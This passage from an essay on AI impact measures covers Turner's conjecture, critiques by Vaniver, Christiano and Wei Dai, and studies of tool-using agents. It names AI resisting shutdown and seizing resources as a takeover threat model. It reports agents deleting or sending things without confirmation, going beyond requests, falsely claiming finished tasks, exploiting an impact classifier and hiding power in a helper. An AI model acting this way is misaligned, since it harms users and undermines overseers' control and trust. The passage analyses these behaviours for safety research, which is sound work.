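The strongest case for defining impact without human values concerns catastrophes. Turner conjectured that when an AI with the wrong goal causes a catastrophe, it is usually because gaining power helps it achieve that goal. The AI resists shutdown or takes over resources because people are in its way, not because its goal is to harm them. If this is right, an agent that completes its task without becoming much more powerful will usually avoid catastrophe. The agent then only has to measure its own abilities, and nobody has to list the harms it might do.

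In 2020, Turner thought the conjecture had a 70% chance of being true. If it was true, he thought an ideal version of AUP had an 85% chance of preventing catastrophe. Together these estimates imply at least a 59% chance that the ideal version would work. But he thought there was only a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe existed.

Turner listed exceptions to the conjecture, including an AI that valued harming people and one that started a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid. His theorems about power-seeking assume an agent that always chooses the best possible action and can see the whole state of the world, which no real agent does. He later added a note that this work treats a reward function as the agent's goal, which he now considers a misconception about how training works. An agent may also be able to hide its power in a helper, like the robot in Armstrong's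 corridor.

The argument therefore supports leaving values out only when the aim is to prevent an AI from disempowering people. It doesn't show that a measure of power would protect the bath water, or anything else whose loss leaves everyone about as capable as before.

Low impact can plausibly be defined without any values only for disasters on that scale, and even then someone has to choose a suitable description of the world. The claim that it needs fewer values than full alignment is much better supported. Designers can include vases in an impact measure and leave out air currents without settling what makes a life go well, though nobody has measured how much smaller this task is. Whether rough values are enough depends on the harm designers want to prevent. A rough account of human needs is enough to classify a takeover as harmful, but it would probably lead an AI to treat the bath water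 as ordinary water, because bath water nearly always is.

### Part of a solution or a way to find one

Some alignment researchers doubted that impact measures would help much even if well defined. When Turner asked why in 2019, a forum member called Vaniver answered that dividing a problem is useful only if the parts don't depend on each other. Vaniver compared low impact to politeness, such as keeping to the pavement to avoid startling birds. Vaniver thought a solution to alignment would probably include an impact measure, but because the measure depends on knowing what matters, working on it separately might bring the solution no closer.

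Vaniver still saw some value in the research, because asking people how two outcomes differ might be an easier way to teach an AI their concepts than asking which outcome is better. Krakovna likewise said in her interview that work on interference and offsetting had clarified what people want from a careful agent, which would be useful even if no advanced AI ever used an impact penalty.

Christiano's doubts came from the bad outcome he thought most likely, a world that AI changes faster and faster until people no longer understand it well enough to steer it. People would want AI to help them negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage new technologies, all of which are large effects. He couldn't see in what sense the bad outcomes would involve more impact than the good ones. He considered low impact a coherent aim for a world that had decided not to transform itself with AI and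 mainly feared doing so by accident, but he thought such a world unlikely.

Wei Dai noted that AUP aims to prevent catastrophic side effects, which is easier than preventing all harmful ones. An AI that was safe only in this sense would be unsuitable for ordinary jobs, such as inventing a better gadget, because it might still do serious but non-catastrophic damage. People might accept that risk only for work that reduces even greater dangers.

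*Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* replies that critics often fault impact measures for failing at something they were never meant to do. This is a fair answer to Christiano, since a measure can be useful for one purpose even if it fails at another. It is a weaker answer to Wei Dai, because Armstrong originally aimed to get useful work from an AI without a full account of human values, and a measure that only prevents catastrophe leaves out much of what makes such work acceptable.

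### Asking a trained model

Designers could use a language model's judgement in place of a formula for R. Language models have learned many concepts that nobody could program, and a current model will readily rate a vase as more important than the air currents around it. In most of this debate, researchers assumed that designers would have to write down their partial account of values.

Naiff and Goel made a similar proposal in 2023, in which people would rate the impact of various outcomes and a separate classifier would learn from their ratings. They recommended doing this only after the model had learned how the world works, so that its learned measure of impact would not change as its knowledge grew. They also warned that an agent might learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Overman and Bayati's penalty, which uses scores from weaker language models, implements a version of this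 proposal.

But a model can recognise a side effect and still cause it. An October 2026 study, *Small agents should know what their tools do*, shows how much work it can take to get a model to refrain. Alexander Kovalenko and Artem Redchych built a simulated office in which an AI assistant manages a calendar, a mailbox, contacts and a task list. Each of its 18 tools has a hidden label that gives the tool's effect and determines how the assistant should behave.

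| Label | Effect | Example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Works out an answer without using stored data | Finding the date of "next Friday" | Skip it if the answer is already known |
| Read | Looks at data without changing it | Listing emails | Avoid repeating it unless something has changed |
| Write | Makes a change that can be corrected later | Moving a meeting | Read the current data first |
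| Destructive | Makes a change that cannot be taken back | Deleting a meeting, sending an email | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Sending an email is labelled destructive even though it only adds a message to the mailbox, because the recipients will have read it. A measure of how much data changed would miss this. The label works because a person has already judged which consequences matter, so it contains a small piece of the partial preferences that Armstrong thought designers would need.

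The assistant had instructions to ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. Before any extra training, the base model still deleted or sent things without confirmation 94 times in the main test. It couldn't see the labels, but requests to delete a meeting or send an email are not hard to interpret. The count alone doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise these actions as irreversible or did and went ahead anyway.

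Further training made the models much better at their tasks. Qwen3-4B, which has about four billion parameters, raised its success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. Caution transferred less well. Models trained without the labels learned to ask for confirmation before using particular tools, but asked much less often when the tools had different names. Kovalenko and Redchych then added the labels, such as "destructive", to the tool descriptions, but this made the models only a little more likely to ask for confirmation before using unfamiliar tools.

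These are small models, and larger ones understand instructions much better. But Kovalenko and Redchych also cite evidence about stronger agents. Li (2026) tested frontier agents in cases where an earlier request might still be going through or the same request had arrived twice. The agents repeated an action that changed data in 56–74% of trials. Giving each request a unique key, so that the receiving system could ignore duplicates, reduced repeated actions from 28% to 4% without requiring any understanding from the agent.

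Labels like these are already used in practice. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive. These labels are advisory, so an agent can ignore them. Trofimov and Novikov's (2026) census of 98,291 tools found that such labels were common but too coarse to show what a tool would do.

An impact penalty lowers the agent's score when R is large, so designers don't have to hope that the agent will act on what it knows. A trained judge could estimate R, and a penalty or an automatic block could make the agent act on that estimate. The judge would then have to be right even about plans the agent chose because they scored well.

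The judge also has to learn from people, who may not notice the worst side effects. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and used a language model to find complaints about how an agent had carried out a task. They excluded cases in which the agent wasn't capable enough and sorted the remaining 4,367 posts into 23 kinds of failure. These included agents that went beyond what users had asked, took consequential actions without approval, or claimed to have done things they hadn't. The count is weak evidence of how often agents fail, because people post mostly about unusual or frustrating experiences, and the search missed about a third of the failures in a sample that people had checked.

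They then asked 73 experienced users about these kinds of failure. The ones users considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These are opinions, not measurements of what users miss, but people who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than others did, perhaps because only those who noticed a failure knew they had experienced it. If so, users' complaints would give a judge plenty of examples of annoying side effects but too few of the most serious ones.
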